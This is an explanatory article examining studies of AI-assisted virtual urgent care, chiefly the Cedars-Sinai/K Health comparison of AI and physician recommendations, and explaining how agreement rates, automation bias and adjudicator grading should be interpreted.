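# Does AI advice change physicians' decisions in virtual urgent care?

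## What happens in an AI-assisted virtual urgent care visit

In virtual urgent care, physicians treat minor but pressing complaints, such as a cough, a sore throat or painful urination, by video or chat instead of in a clinic. In some services, an AI system interviews the patient before the physician appears, then suggests a diagnosis and a plan to the physician, who makes the decision. The question is whether the AI's advice changes that decision, and whether patients are better off when it does.

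The best-known study does not establish whether AI advice changes physicians' decisions. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) examined 461 visits to Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic of the Los Angeles hospital group Cedars-Sinai. Physicians who graded the cases afterwards rated the AI recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the treating physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%. The result drew national press coverage, according to Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*. But nobody knows whether the treating physicians had read the AI recommendations, so the grades cannot show whether the advice influenced their decisions.

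### One visit, from chat to prescription

A hypothetical 45-year-old woman has felt burning when urinating since yesterday and has already had two bladder infections this year. She is about the average age in the study, where urinary complaints accounted for 94 of the 461 visits.

A patient opens the app and types in her complaint. She then answers a chat program's questions about her symptoms and medical history, with later questions depending on her earlier answers. Patients answer 25 questions on average, in about five minutes. The system also pulls relevant information from her hospital record, such as chronic conditions, medications and allergies. The app then shows her information about conditions associated with symptoms like hers, and she can choose to start a video visit.

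The system uses her answers and her record to rank possible diagnoses and suggest prescriptions, laboratory tests and referrals. (If it estimates a mid-range chance that she needs an emergency department, it withholds all of these and suggests only that the physician consider sending her there.) For this patient, it might rank bladder infection first and suggest a urinalysis and a urine culture before any antibiotic. A culture grows the bacteria from a urine sample so that the laboratory can see which drugs kill them. That matters when infections keep coming back, because resistant bacteria may be the reason. Joshua Pevnick, a senior author of the study, cited this situation in Cedars-Sinai's *Artificial Intelligence Has Potential to Aid Physician Decisions During Virtual Urgent Care* (2025) as one where the AI did especially well.

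The physician opens the case in the electronic health record and first sees a summary of the symptoms and the history of the illness, along with related items such as overdue care. During the study, which ran from 12 June to 14 July 2024, physicians had to scroll down to reach the AI recommendations, and Zeltzer and colleagues could not establish who did. Caroline Goldzweig, a senior author, called this the study's "major uncertainty".

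The physician then talks with the patient by video, makes a diagnosis, and enters it in the hospital's record with orders for the culture, an antibiotic, and perhaps a referral for an in-person examination. The average visit lasted 17.7 minutes. Afterwards, the patient receives a summary and can return for follow-up.

The scrolling was specific to one interface at one time. K Health, which developed the AI and runs the clinic in a joint venture with Cedars-Sinai, also has an affiliated virtual practice across 48 US states. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) reports that clinicians in that practice reviewed the AI's list of diagnoses together with the intake summary at the start of the visit. This arrangement can make the advice harder to miss than when clinicians have to scroll to see it.

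### What kind of AI gives the advice

K Health's system is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of separate models. Each model is a classifier that takes in the patient's answers and record and returns a probability for each condition on a fixed list. Some of the models use boosting, which builds many small decision rules in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Others are neural networks, which learn layers of numerical weights from examples. K Health trained the models on visit records from a large US telehealth clinic and added hand-written rules based on guidelines and medical knowledge. A guideline rule could, for instance, lead the system to recommend a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections.

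In the version that Zeltzer and colleagues described in 2023, each classifier handled a group of related conditions, such as urinary and genital ones, and the whole system covered 156 common adult conditions. The clinician saw at most five diagnoses, typically two or three.

*A patient like me* (2019) describes how the early K Health app learned from the way physicians had dealt with similar patients, unlike programs that turn textbooks into rules. Such a model learns what physicians recorded, which is not always what the patient had. In November 2022 K Health also retrained its models for six conditions in women, including bladder infection, on cases from the practice where the AI was already giving advice. The model's earlier suggestions may have influenced some of the diagnoses in those cases, which would make later agreement between the model and clinicians partly circular.

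Most later studies have instead tested large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and learn to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. They are a type of general-purpose AI, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. K Health's classifiers choose from a closed list and return a few structured items that a physician can accept or ignore, whereas a language model can name any disease, give reasons in fluent prose and answer follow-up questions. The reasons might help a physician spot a mistake, or they might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease consultations, warns of the second possibility, saying that users easily overlook confabulations (plausible statements that the model has made up) because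 people tend to defer to automated aids.

So a finding about one kind of system does not automatically apply to the other. In *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to August 2026 and found only six eligible studies. The two that used large numbers of routine virtual visits were both about K Health's system, while the language models appeared mainly in simulations and written cases.

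### Agreement, influence and error

A physician and an AI system can agree without either having influenced the other, and advice can influence a physician for better or worse. The terms below distinguish these cases. The examples all concern the patient with repeated bladder infections.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concordance | The AI recommendation and the final decision match, whatever the cause | The AI recommendation is a urine culture before any antibiotic, and the physician orders exactly that |
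| Override | The physician has seen the AI recommendation and departs from it | The physician reads the suggestion of a culture and prescribes an antibiotic straight away |
| Deference | The physician adopts the recommendation because the AI gave it | The physician meant to prescribe straight away, sees the suggestion and switches to the culture without considering why |
| Automation bias | A tendency to favour automated advice over contrary evidence or one's own judgement | The patient mentions fever and back pain, which suggest a kidney infection, but the physician gives more weight to "bladder infection" at the top of the list |
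| Over-reliance | The physician follows AI advice that is wrong | The AI recommendation is a sulfa antibiotic, the patient is allergic to sulfa drugs, and the physician prescribes it |
| Under-reliance | The physician passes over AI advice that is correct | The patient needs the culture, the AI recommendation includes it, and the physician leaves it out |

Concordance is the easiest of these to count, but also the easiest to misread, because physicians can agree with an AI without being influenced by it. In a randomised study, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* (2021), physicians who never saw the AI's list still gave a diagnosis that was on it 55.1% of the time, compared with 70.2% for physicians who saw the list. In that setting, the list accounted for about 15 percentage points of the agreement, and the rest would have occurred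 anyway.

A physician can override the AI's recommendation only after seeing it, which is hard to verify when the physician has to scroll down to see it. If our patient's physician never scrolled, the immediate prescription differed from the AI recommendation but was not an override. Deference is not in itself an error. The physician who switched to the culture without thinking about it did the right thing for this patient, but the same habit would have done harm if the advice had been bad.

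In K Health's own practice, the AI's list included the clinician's diagnosis in 98.9% of bladder infections (Zeltzer and colleagues, 2023). Kueper observed in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support* (2023) that urinary infections are generally among the easier diagnoses for people too. Physicians and the AI have more room to disagree about whether to order a culture and which drug to prescribe. Zehavi Kugler of K Health, who co-wrote the 461-visit study, told HCPLive (2025) that some physicians consider urinary infections too trivial to need help with, and that the study had proved them wrong. The study may well have shown that physicians left out useful tests, but it could not show that they had dismissed the AI's advice. A physician who skipped the culture may have rejected the suggestion or may never have scrolled to it. Only rejecting it would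 be under-reliance, and the two problems need different remedies.

### Where the idea of automation bias comes from

In the allergy example, the physician who prescribes the wrong antibiotic after the AI suggests it might have made the same mistake alone. Showing that automation causes errors requires a comparison with people who work without it. Researchers first made that comparison in cockpit studies.

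The psychologist Linda Skitka studied the problem for NASA in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier and others. Her report *Automation* (1998) divides the errors into two kinds. An omission error happens when people fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it. In our patient's case, the AI recommendation contains no warning of a kidney infection, so the physician never asks about fever. A commission error happens when people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it. An example would be prescribing the sulfa drug when the record clearly shows the allergy.

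Skitka's team gave 80 students a simplified flight task with gauges to watch and a map to follow. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. They knew that the gauges and map were always right and that the aid was not always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce an event six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

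Overall, the aid in the experiment helped: students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore improve average performance while introducing a new class of mistakes, which a study that reports only the average will miss. The students also underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Doubting a system in general evidently does not make people check its individual instructions.

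Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a cockpit display wrongly announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the professional pilots beforehand of five other signs of a fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. They then stated on a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found, in *Automation Bias*, that pilots tended to "remember" confirming signs that had not been there. This is a reason for caution about any study that relies on physicians' own accounts of how they used a recommendation.

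An experiment in medicine found the same pattern as in the cockpit. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) had 120 medical students near the end of their training prescribe for invented patients, each with one genuine error in their medication list. The students missed the error in 49% of cases without alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% when a faulty system failed to flag it. When the faulty system raised a false alarm about a safe drug, they withheld that drug in 64% of cases, compared with 7% without alerts. They had been told to double-check every alert against a drug reference that was one click away. These percentages can't be assumed to apply to a clinic like Cedars-Sinai Connect, because the participants were students rather than experienced physicians, and an alert about one drug is simpler than a diagnosis with a treatment plan.

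Aviation research also supplied the idea that people can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called "misuse," or too little, which they called "disuse." The closest terms in medicine are over-reliance and under-reliance.

### Why it matters that the visit is remote

In a clinic, a physician who suspected our patient's infection had reached her kidneys could tap her back over them to see whether it hurt, and could test a urine sample on the spot. On video, the physician has only what the patient reports and what the camera shows. For many complaints that is enough. The American Medical Association's *Telehealth, in-person diagnoses match up nearly 90% of the time* reports the overall result of a large comparison by the Mayo Clinic neurologist Bart Demaerschalk and his co-authors, though Ba Srada and colleagues point out that the match varied by specialty and complaint.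 When an examination would have settled the question, the remote physician has one less independent way to discover that an AI recommendation is wrong.

The average visit lasts under 18 minutes. In that time, the physician has to listen to the patient, decide what to do, and handle the orders, along with any checking of the AI's suggestions against the record.

The history itself is a less obvious difficulty. Traditionally the physician takes it, and Kueper notes that its quality depends on how well patients recall and describe their symptoms and on the interviewer's technique. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, patients first answer questions from a chat program. If our patient gets no question about fever, the gap affects both the AI recommendation and the summary that the physician reads before the call. The physician has to ask about fever, because comparing the two won't reveal the omission. In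 some of the 461 visits, patients told the physician something different from what they had typed, and the physicians could adjust to the new information, but the AI recommendation had been fixed before the call.

The AI may also have influenced a physician who never scrolled down to its recommendations, because the physician had still read a history shaped by its questions. The patient had seen the app's information about conditions like hers, and may have opened the call by saying that she had a bladder infection.

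## Counting how often the physician and the AI agree

In the Cedars-Sinai study, the AI recommendation matched the physician's final decision in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%). Zeltzer and colleagues chose which visits to count and what had to match, and other choices, some equally defensible, would have produced a different rate from the same clinic in the same month.

### From 1,023 visits to 461

Adults with acute symptoms made 1,023 visits to the clinic during the study period. The researchers excluded more than half of these visits in four steps.

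| Reason for dropping visits | Dropped | Left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (All acute visits) | | 1,023 |
| Symptoms other than respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental | 290 | 733 |
| Incomplete records | 94 | 639 |
| The AI withheld its recommendation | 133 | 506 |
| A clinician who was not a physician handled the visit | 45 | 461 |

The first step probably makes the AI look better than it would have otherwise. The researchers decided in advance to keep the symptoms on which the AI had done well in their 2023 study. But that study measured accuracy as agreement with clinicians who could see the AI's list, so in effect they selected the new sample for agreement. In 2023, clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 95.9% of visits for burning urination, 49.3% of visits for a rash and 21.0% of visits for mouth sores. Rashes were not among the five groups that the 2025 study kept.

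Most of the 94 incomplete records had technical causes. In 36 cases the video recording was missing, which probably has little to do with how well the AI performed. In another 55 the patient's intake answers were missing or partial. When answers are lost, the patient gets worse AI support or none, and the concordance rate doesn't count this failure.

The 133 withheld recommendations matter more, because they make up a fifth of the visits with complete records. Leaving them out makes the AI look better, because it is scored only where it was confident. A system that withheld more often would probably show higher concordance. The omission may also make the physicians look better, since they had to treat these patients of uncertain urgency anyway and any mistakes they made are absent from the results. If every withheld recommendation counted as a failure to match, concordance would fall from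 56.8% to about 45% (assuming physicians handled the same share of these visits as of the others). That would be a harsh way to score a deliberate safety feature, but the rates of full recommendation and concordance should at least be read together. The AI gave a full recommendation in 79% of visits with complete records, and physicians' decisions matched it in 57% of those they handled.

Excluding the 45 visits with other clinicians limits the result to physicians. This could make the human decisions look better if those clinicians followed guidelines less closely than physicians did, but the direction of any bias is unknown.

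### One mismatch is enough

A set of predefined rules compared the AI recommendation with the structured data in the patient's record. A visit was concordant only if all five of these items matched:

- the diagnosis group, such as viral respiratory conditions
- the prescription, including the drug's class, type and dose
- the types of laboratory test
- any non-urgent referral, to in-person or specialist care
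- any urgent referral, to an urgent care center or emergency department

This rule allows more variation in diagnoses than in drugs. Suppose the AI and the physician both diagnose our patient with a bladder infection, order a culture and choose the same antibiotic, but the physician prescribes a different dose. The visit counts as nonconcordant, just as it would if the AI had suggested an antibiotic at home and the physician had sent her to an emergency department.

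The agreement rate also falls quickly when several items must all match. If each of five independent items agrees 90% of the time, all five agree in 59% of visits (0.9⁵ = 0.59). With three items the figure would be 73%, and with ten it would be 35%. Five independent items would give a combined rate of 56.8% if each agreed about 89% of the time. So an AI and a physician who disagree in 43% of visits can still agree on about 89% of the individual choices.

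The items are not independent. A physician who reaches a different diagnosis from the AI will usually choose a different drug and different tests too, so mismatches tend to occur in the same visits. If each of five items agrees in 90% of visits, all five could agree in as few as 50% of visits, if no two mismatches occur in the same visit, or as many as 90%, if they always occur together. The separate rates therefore can't be worked out from the combined rate, and anyone judging such a study needs all five.

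Some of those items would agree often by chance alone. Few people with a cough need an emergency department. If the AI and the physician each sent a random 5% of patients there, they would still agree on urgent referral in 90.5% of visits, nearly always because neither referred. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that could have remained:

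κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Assessing ChatGPT-4 as a clinical decision support tool in neuro-oncology radiotherapy* shows how much correcting for chance can matter. ChatGPT-4 matched a hospital's tumor board in 76.0% of cases (kappa 0.606) and written guidelines in 76.7% of the simpler cases (kappa 0.420). These kappas imply that chance alone would produce about 39% agreement in the first comparison and 60% in the second. The 56.8% from Cedars-Sinai and the other rates below are uncorrected percentages.

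### How a longer list or a wider category raises the rate

The 2023 study by Zeltzer and colleagues covered 102,059 visits to K Health's affiliated practice between October 2022 and January 2023, and compared only diagnoses. The clinician's final diagnosis was on the AI's list of up to five in 84.2% of visits, and at the top of the list in 60.9%. These figures describe a version of the system that is now almost four years old.

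The two rates differ only in how much of the list counts. The gap was large for patients with a sore throat, with 88.1% of final diagnoses on the list but only 39.1% at the top. More recently, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) found the same effect with a language model in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*. They had Google's system AMIE interview patients before urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic. In the 98 cases they analyzed, AMIE's first diagnosis matched the final one in 56%, its first three included it in 75%, and its first seven included it in 90%.

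Brodeur and colleagues also used a better reference than the physician's decision on the day. Three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined each final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks later. But this reference was not fully independent of the AI, because the treating clinicians had received AMIE's list before the appointment and no test confirmed the diagnosis in the chart in 52 of the 98 cases. In 16 of 60 completed surveys, however, the clinicians reported having had no chance to review the material.

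Like a longer list, a broader diagnostic category makes agreement more likely, though a narrower category is more useful to the physician. When K Health retrained its models, agreement on vulvovaginitis, an inflammation of the vulva and vagina, fell from 96.3% to 79.8%. According to Zeltzer and colleagues, this was probably because the label had covered all vaginal conditions and now excluded yeast infections and bacterial vaginosis.

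The agreement rate also depends on which conditions patients have. In the 2023 study, agreement was 9.2 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the difference disappeared once the researchers compared patients with the same diagnosis. Bladder infections made up a fifth of all visits, and the AI almost always listed the clinician's diagnosis in those cases, but it did so in only 32.9% of asthma cases. A clinic with more asthma and fewer bladder infections would report a lower rate with the same software.

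For the 2023 sample, the researchers started with 117,795 completed visits. They excluded 9,946 in which the clinician recorded only a symptom, an administrative task or a vague diagnosis such as "bacterial infection, unspecified," and 5,790 with more than one diagnosis. If all of these had counted as disagreements, the agreement rate would have been 73.0% instead of 84.2%. If they had all counted as agreements, it would have been 86.3%. Kueper pointed out that the sample also leaves out 372,910 people who finished the AI interview but never completed a visit, so nobody knows how often a clinician would have agreed with the AI about them.

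### Doctronic: 81% and 99.2%

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest rates of agreement. The study covered 500 consecutive urgent care telehealth visits in March 2025 with Doctronic, a system that combines more than 100 language-model agents. Doctronic interviewed each patient and wrote a full medical note, with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan. A clinician then saw the patient by video. The AI's and the clinician's first diagnoses matched in 81% of visits, at least one of the AI's top four matched in 95.4%, and the treatment plans were compatible in 99.2%. All the researchers own equity in Doctronic.

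The clinicians received the AI's note before the visit and were free to ignore it. But in all four pairs of notes that Hayat and colleagues published, the clinician referred the reader to the "intake" for part of the history. The researchers acknowledge that reading the AI's note first may have made clinicians more likely to agree with it, and they describe their findings as "agreement, not accuracy."

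The grading was also lenient. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, judged whether the two notes matched, and it was instructed to accept a diagnosis that was a subtype or complication of the other. By that standard, "leg swelling" matches "deep vein thrombosis," a potentially fatal blood clot, so a clinician who missed the clot and recorded only the swelling would have counted as agreeing with an AI that caught it. Two treatment plans counted as compatible even if they used different drugs of the same class or only one included a confirming test. At Cedars-Sinai, either difference would have made the visit nonconcordant.

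In one of the published pairs, the patient was a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat, an upset stomach and a headache. The AI ranked a viral throat infection first and suggested a strep test, with an antibiotic only if the test was positive. On the video call, the clinician learned that the woman's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep. The clinician gave the woman the same diagnosis and decided to treat it. The language model scored the first diagnoses as different and the plans as compatible. For the plan, the clinician had written little more in the note than that they had reviewed the "plan of care from intake" with the patient.

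The language model also missed some matches. A physician reviewed 97 visits in which it had found no match between the first diagnoses and concluded that the diagnoses were the same in 36 of them. The model had usually missed the match because the clinician had written something vague, such as "viral infection." Counting these 36 visits as matches would raise the agreement rate from 81% to about 88%. But the physician reviewed only mismatches, so the review could not have lowered the rate. The 2023 study had excluded many vague diagnoses.

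### A nurse phone line that physicians often overruled

Agreement was much lower on a phone line where nurses use software to decide how urgently callers need care. *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* (Fogelson, Russi and colleagues, 2026) covers 15,196 calls in which a nurse at a Midwestern health system consulted an emergency physician about the software's recommendation. The physician agreed with it in 56.0% of calls, chose a less urgent level of care in 34.0% and a more urgent one in 10.0%.

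This software runs the Schmitt-Thompson protocols, a set of questions that clinicians write, review and update every year. It does not use machine learning. ClearTriage's *Office-Hours Telephone Triage Protocols User's Guide 2024* (2024) explains that the questions go from the most serious possibilities to the least, and that each belongs to a level of care, from calling an ambulance to staying at home. Fogelson and colleagues describe such tools as conservative by design, which would explain why physicians lowered the urgency more than three times as often as they raised it.

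The nurses' choice of calls probably lowered the agreement rate as well. The line now handles more than 400,000 calls a year, and nurses consulted a physician on fewer than 17,000 in almost four years. The health system encouraged them to consult one when the software recommended immediate care, and they presumably also did so when they doubted its advice. If physicians had reviewed a random sample, agreement might have been far higher. Some disagreements also arose from clinic hours rather than the patient's condition. If the software recommended an appointment within four hours and the clinic was about to close, the physician had to send the caller to an emergency department or let them wait longer, and either choice counted as a disagreement.

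### Why the rates cannot be ranked

| Study | What had to match | Rate | What the clinician had seen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeltzer and colleagues, 2025 | Diagnosis group, drug and dose, tests, both kinds of referral | 56.8% | Unknown; the advice was further down the screen |
| Zeltzer and colleagues, 2023 | Final diagnosis anywhere in a list of up to five | 84.2% | The list |
| Zeltzer and colleagues, 2023 | Final diagnosis at the top of the list | 60.9% | The list |
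| Hayat and colleagues | First diagnosis, loosely matched | 81% | The AI's full note |
| Hayat and colleagues | Compatible treatment plan | 99.2% | The AI's full note |
| Fogelson and colleagues | Level of urgency, in calls that nurses selected | 56.0% | The software's recommendation |

The rates in the last column measure different things, so they don't show that Doctronic is better than K Health's system, or that physicians trust K Health's AI about as much as nurses' triage software. The 56.8% is the share of visits that passed a strict five-part test, while the 56.0% is the share of unusually doubtful calls in which a physician accepted a single recommendation, so their closeness is a coincidence. Doctronic's two rates differ even though both come from the same 500 visits, and the same language model gave those pairs of notes an average similarity score of only 6.1 out of 10. Ba Srada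 and colleagues declined to pool the studies in their review for similar reasons, and judged both K Health studies to be at serious risk of bias.

High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. If a physician prescribes a sulfa drug that the AI suggested to a patient who is allergic to it, every item matches and the visit counts as concordant. When the two give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in their accuracy comes from the visits where they disagree. If they give exactly the same diagnosis in 81% of visits, their accuracy can differ by at most 19 percentage points, but both could be right in nearly all visits or wrong in most.

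Agreement can also be low when both parties are right. Two physicians may choose different, equally good painkillers. Physicians also disagree about diagnoses more than a patient might expect. In the 2023 study, three clinicians separately chose the most likely diagnosis for 220 cases from the AI interview alone, without seeing the AI's list or the original clinician's answer. All three agreed in 58.2% of cases, or about 69% agreement between any two of them. In the cases where all three agreed, the AI had ranked their diagnosis first 75.8% of the time, and the original clinician had recorded it 74.2% of the time. Some of the original clinicians who disagreed with the panel may have been right, since they had talked to the patient and the three reviewers had not. Still, the original clinician's final decision differed from a unanimous panel in about a quarter of cases, which makes it an unreliable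 standard for measuring an AI's accuracy.

### A checklist for reading an agreement rate

1. Which visits are missing? Recalculate the rate with the excluded visits counted first as disagreements and then as agreements. If the two results are far apart, the exclusions matter more than the headline number.
2. How often did the AI give no recommendation? A rate without this number rewards a system for staying silent on hard cases.
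3. How many items had to match? Ask for the rate on each one, especially drugs and urgent referrals, where a mismatch can do the most harm.
4. How close did a match have to be? Check how many diagnoses the AI could list, how broad the categories were, and whether a different dose counted as a mismatch.
5. Who decided what matched? If a language model did, someone should have checked a sample of its matches as well as its mismatches.
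6. How much agreement would chance produce, and how often do two physicians agree on the same cases?
7. What had the clinician seen before deciding? If the answer is "the AI's advice," the clinician's decision is not an independent test of it. Check also whether the clinician learned something on the call that the AI never had.
8. Which way did the disagreements go? Sending too many people to an emergency department and sending too few can produce the same agreement rate.
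9. Did anyone establish who was right, using test results, follow-up or reviewers who did not know which answer came from the AI?

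## Grading the advice and the decision when they differ

When the AI and the physician disagreed, Zeltzer and colleagues relied on four adjudicators to judge which was right. The adjudicators were physicians in family, internal or emergency medicine, each with at least 10 years' experience, and the figures reported in the news came from their grades.

### How the adjudicators reached a grade

Two adjudicators examined each visit separately and spent about 20 minutes on it. They read the patient's answers to the chat program, a transcript of the video call, and the physician's diagnosis and orders. They did not know who the patient and physician were, but they knew which recommendations came from the AI. Each gave one grade to the AI recommendation and another to the physician's decision.

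| Grade | Example from the study |
| --- | --- |
| Optimal (an appropriate diagnosis, and management that follows guidelines) | Ordering a urinalysis and a urine culture for a patient with repeated urinary infections instead of treating at once |
| Reasonable | Ordering a bacterial culture for a sore throat with a Centor score of 1 |
| Inadequate | Prescribing an antibiotic for a viral infection |
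| Potentially harmful | Prescribing a drug without taking account of a known allergy |

The Centor score counts signs of strep throat, so a patient who scores 1 probably does not have it. On the grading scale, a physician who gave our patient an antibiotic without a culture would get "inadequate," and one who gave her the sulfa drug despite her allergy would get "potentially harmful."

If the two adjudicators' grades for either the AI or the physician were more than one level apart, such as "optimal" and "inadequate," a third adjudicator joined them. The three discussed the visit and then each recorded a final grade, without having to agree. When the AI and the physician received different grades, an adjudicator summarized the reasons.

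The line between "reasonable" and "inadequate" is unclear. Zeltzer and colleagues give treating a probably viral sore throat, against guidelines, as an example of a reasonable decision, and prescribing antibiotics for a viral condition as an example of an inadequate one. An adjudicator could give the same prescription either grade. Throat cultures at a Centor score of 1 also fit both grades. The study uses one as an example of "reasonable," but adjudicators cited needless cultures at scores of 0 or 1 among their reasons for marking physicians down to "inadequate" or worse. A third adjudicator joined only when grades were at least two levels apart, so a disagreement between "reasonable" and "inadequate" would not have led to a third review.

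### How 284 visits stand in for 461

The adjudicators graded all 199 visits in which the AI and the physician differed, but only a random 85 of the 262 in which they agreed. To restore the true proportions, the researchers counted each of those 85 as 262 / 85 = 3.08 visits. They also divided each visit's weight evenly among its adjudicators. One adjudicator's grade therefore usually counts as 3.08 × ½ = 1.54 visits when the AI and the physician agreed, and as a third of a visit when they differed and three adjudicators graded the visit.

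This was a sensible way to save time, since concordant visits reveal little about whether the advice or the decision was better. Only 2 of the 85 sampled visits needed a third adjudicator. But the estimate of overall quality depends heavily on this small sample, which represents more than half of all visits.

### Where the AI's lead came from

The table shows the weighted results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

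| Grade | AI recommendation | Physician's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 77.1% (72.7–80.9) | 67.1% (62.9–71.1) |
| Reasonable | 9.1% (6.6–12.4) | 12.1% (9.3–15.7) |
| Inadequate | 11.1% (8.5–14.3) | 16.1% (13.2–19.4) |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% (1.4–5.2) | 4.6% (2.9–7.3) |

The AI's advice was graded potentially harmful in about 13 visits and the physicians' decisions in about 21, and the intervals overlap. These numbers are too small to establish that the AI's advice was safer, although overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference.

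The AI and the physician received equal grades in 67.9% of visits (64.8–70.9). The AI received the higher grade in 20.8% (17.8–24.0) and the physician in 11.3% (9.0–14.2). The equal grades include about 5% of all visits, in which both were inadequate or both were potentially harmful.

Summaries of the study have misreported these numbers. K Health (2025) said in a press release that the AI "matched" doctors' decisions in two-thirds of cases, but the decisions matched in 56.8% of visits. Two-thirds is the share of visits in which the AI and the physician received equal grades, which can happen even when their plans differ. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* reports that the AI scored higher in 64% of the visits where it and the physician differed. That percentage applies only to the 111 of those visits in which the grades were unequal and at least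 one was "inadequate" or worse. Across all 199 visits where they differed, the AI scored higher in at most 48%, because it scored higher in only about 96 visits in the whole sample.

The AI's advantage also varied a great deal by complaint:

| Complaint | AI better | Physician better | AI's net lead, in visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Urinary | 40.8% (33.9–48.2) | 9.2% (4.8–16.8) | 28 |
| Respiratory | 15.9% (12.7–19.9) | 11.7% (8.8–15.4) | 13 |
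| Vaginal | 14.4% (6.7–28.0) | 14.4% (6.7–28.0) | 0 |

The last column is the difference between the two percentages multiplied by the weighted number of visits. The AI's net lead over the whole sample was about 44 visits. Urinary complaints accounted for nearly two-thirds of that lead but only a fifth of the visits. Without them, the AI would have been better in about 16% of visits and the physician in about 12%. Much of the AI's overall lead may reflect one habit, treating repeated urinary infections without a culture. If so, a simple reminder on the ordering screen to order a culture might achieve a good part of what the AI could.

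### What the physicians and the AI got wrong

Zeltzer and colleagues analyzed the adjudicators' reasons in the 111 visits with unequal grades and at least one serious shortcoming. The AI received the higher grade in 71 of them and the physician in 40. The percentages below are shares of all 111 visits.

When physicians' decisions were rated worse than the AI's advice, the most common reason was that they had omitted useful tests or treated without enough justification (22.8%). They also departed from guidelines in other ways (16.3%), such as prescribing oral steroids for viral infections or a third-line antibiotic for an uncomplicated urinary infection. In another 15.2%, they failed to refer a patient for in-person care, sometimes after several video visits for the same problem.

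The AI's most common fault was recommending unnecessary emergency department visits (8.0%), for example for young, healthy patients with COVID-19. It also omitted needed in-person referrals (5.9%). For instance, it did not suggest an ear, nose and throat specialist for a patient who had had three sinus infections within a year. In 4.4% of the visits, the physician could see on video that the AI's diagnosis was wrong, as in cases of a burst blood vessel in the white of the eye or thrush in the mouth. Zeltzer and colleagues suggest that patients' photographs could help with such cases.

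In a further 6.2%, patients gave the physician a different account from the one they had typed, for instance by mentioning a recent COVID-19 infection or contradicting themselves about shortness of breath. The AI is marked down in these cases, even though it never received the new information, because the physician can still open the outdated recommendation during the call, and it could mislead them and put the patient at risk.

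The study's abstract concludes that the AI was better at identifying critical red flags, and co-author Zehavi Kugler repeated this in HCPLive's *Redefining the Doctor Visit* (2025). The evidence for this is thin. Physicians overlooked risk factors or red flags in 4.4% of the 111 visits (about five), and the AI did so in 3.1% (about three). In one of the AI's misses, a patient with a history of congestive heart failure had a cough at night and breathlessness when lying down, which can mean that the condition is getting worse. The claim looks stronger if every omitted in-person referral counts as a missed red flag, since physicians omitted more of them.

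### Reading a transcript instead of watching the visit

The adjudicators had no video, which matters most for decisions about urgency. The study's examples of potentially harmful decisions include failing to send a patient with COVID-19, fatigue and shortness of breath to an emergency department. But the adjudicators also marked the AI down for sending COVID-19 patients there unnecessarily. Medical Economics' *Are you smarter than an AI algorithm?* (2025) describes how a physician might recognize a COVID-19 patient's reported shortness of breath as minor congestion, while the AI would cautiously refer the patient to the emergency room.

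A physician who sees on video that a patient is breathing comfortably may not mention it. An adjudicator reading the transcript then finds a complaint of breathlessness and no reason for keeping the patient at home, and may conclude that the physician missed an emergency. Zeltzer and colleagues acknowledge the adjudicators' lack of video as a limitation. It probably made physicians look worse, at least on referrals, though nobody has measured by how much.

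### Adjudicators who knew which answer was the AI's

Knowing the source could have biased the grades in either direction. Physicians grading the cases might sympathize with a colleague who had less than 18 minutes for the visit, or favor a product in which they have an interest. Arman Shahriar, a physician writing in Sensible Medicine, worried about the second possibility because K Health paid for the study and its employees took part in the adjudication. Eight of the eleven authors worked for the company. Cedars-Sinai, K Health's partner in the clinic, also had an interest.

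In reply to such concerns, the paper states that Dan Zeltzer of Tel Aviv University and Joshua Pevnick of Cedars-Sinai were responsible for the design. It also says that Zeltzer supervised the statistics, that he, Pevnick and Caroline Goldzweig, also of Cedars-Sinai, led the interpretation and writing with full independence, and that K Health reviewed the draft only to keep out confidential information. The paper's list of contributions suggests less separation. Six K Health employees appear under conception and design, where Pevnick does not, and two appear among the people who drafted the article. This doesn't show that anyone skewed a grade, but independent interpretation of the results can't remove bias introduced when the adjudicators graded the visits.

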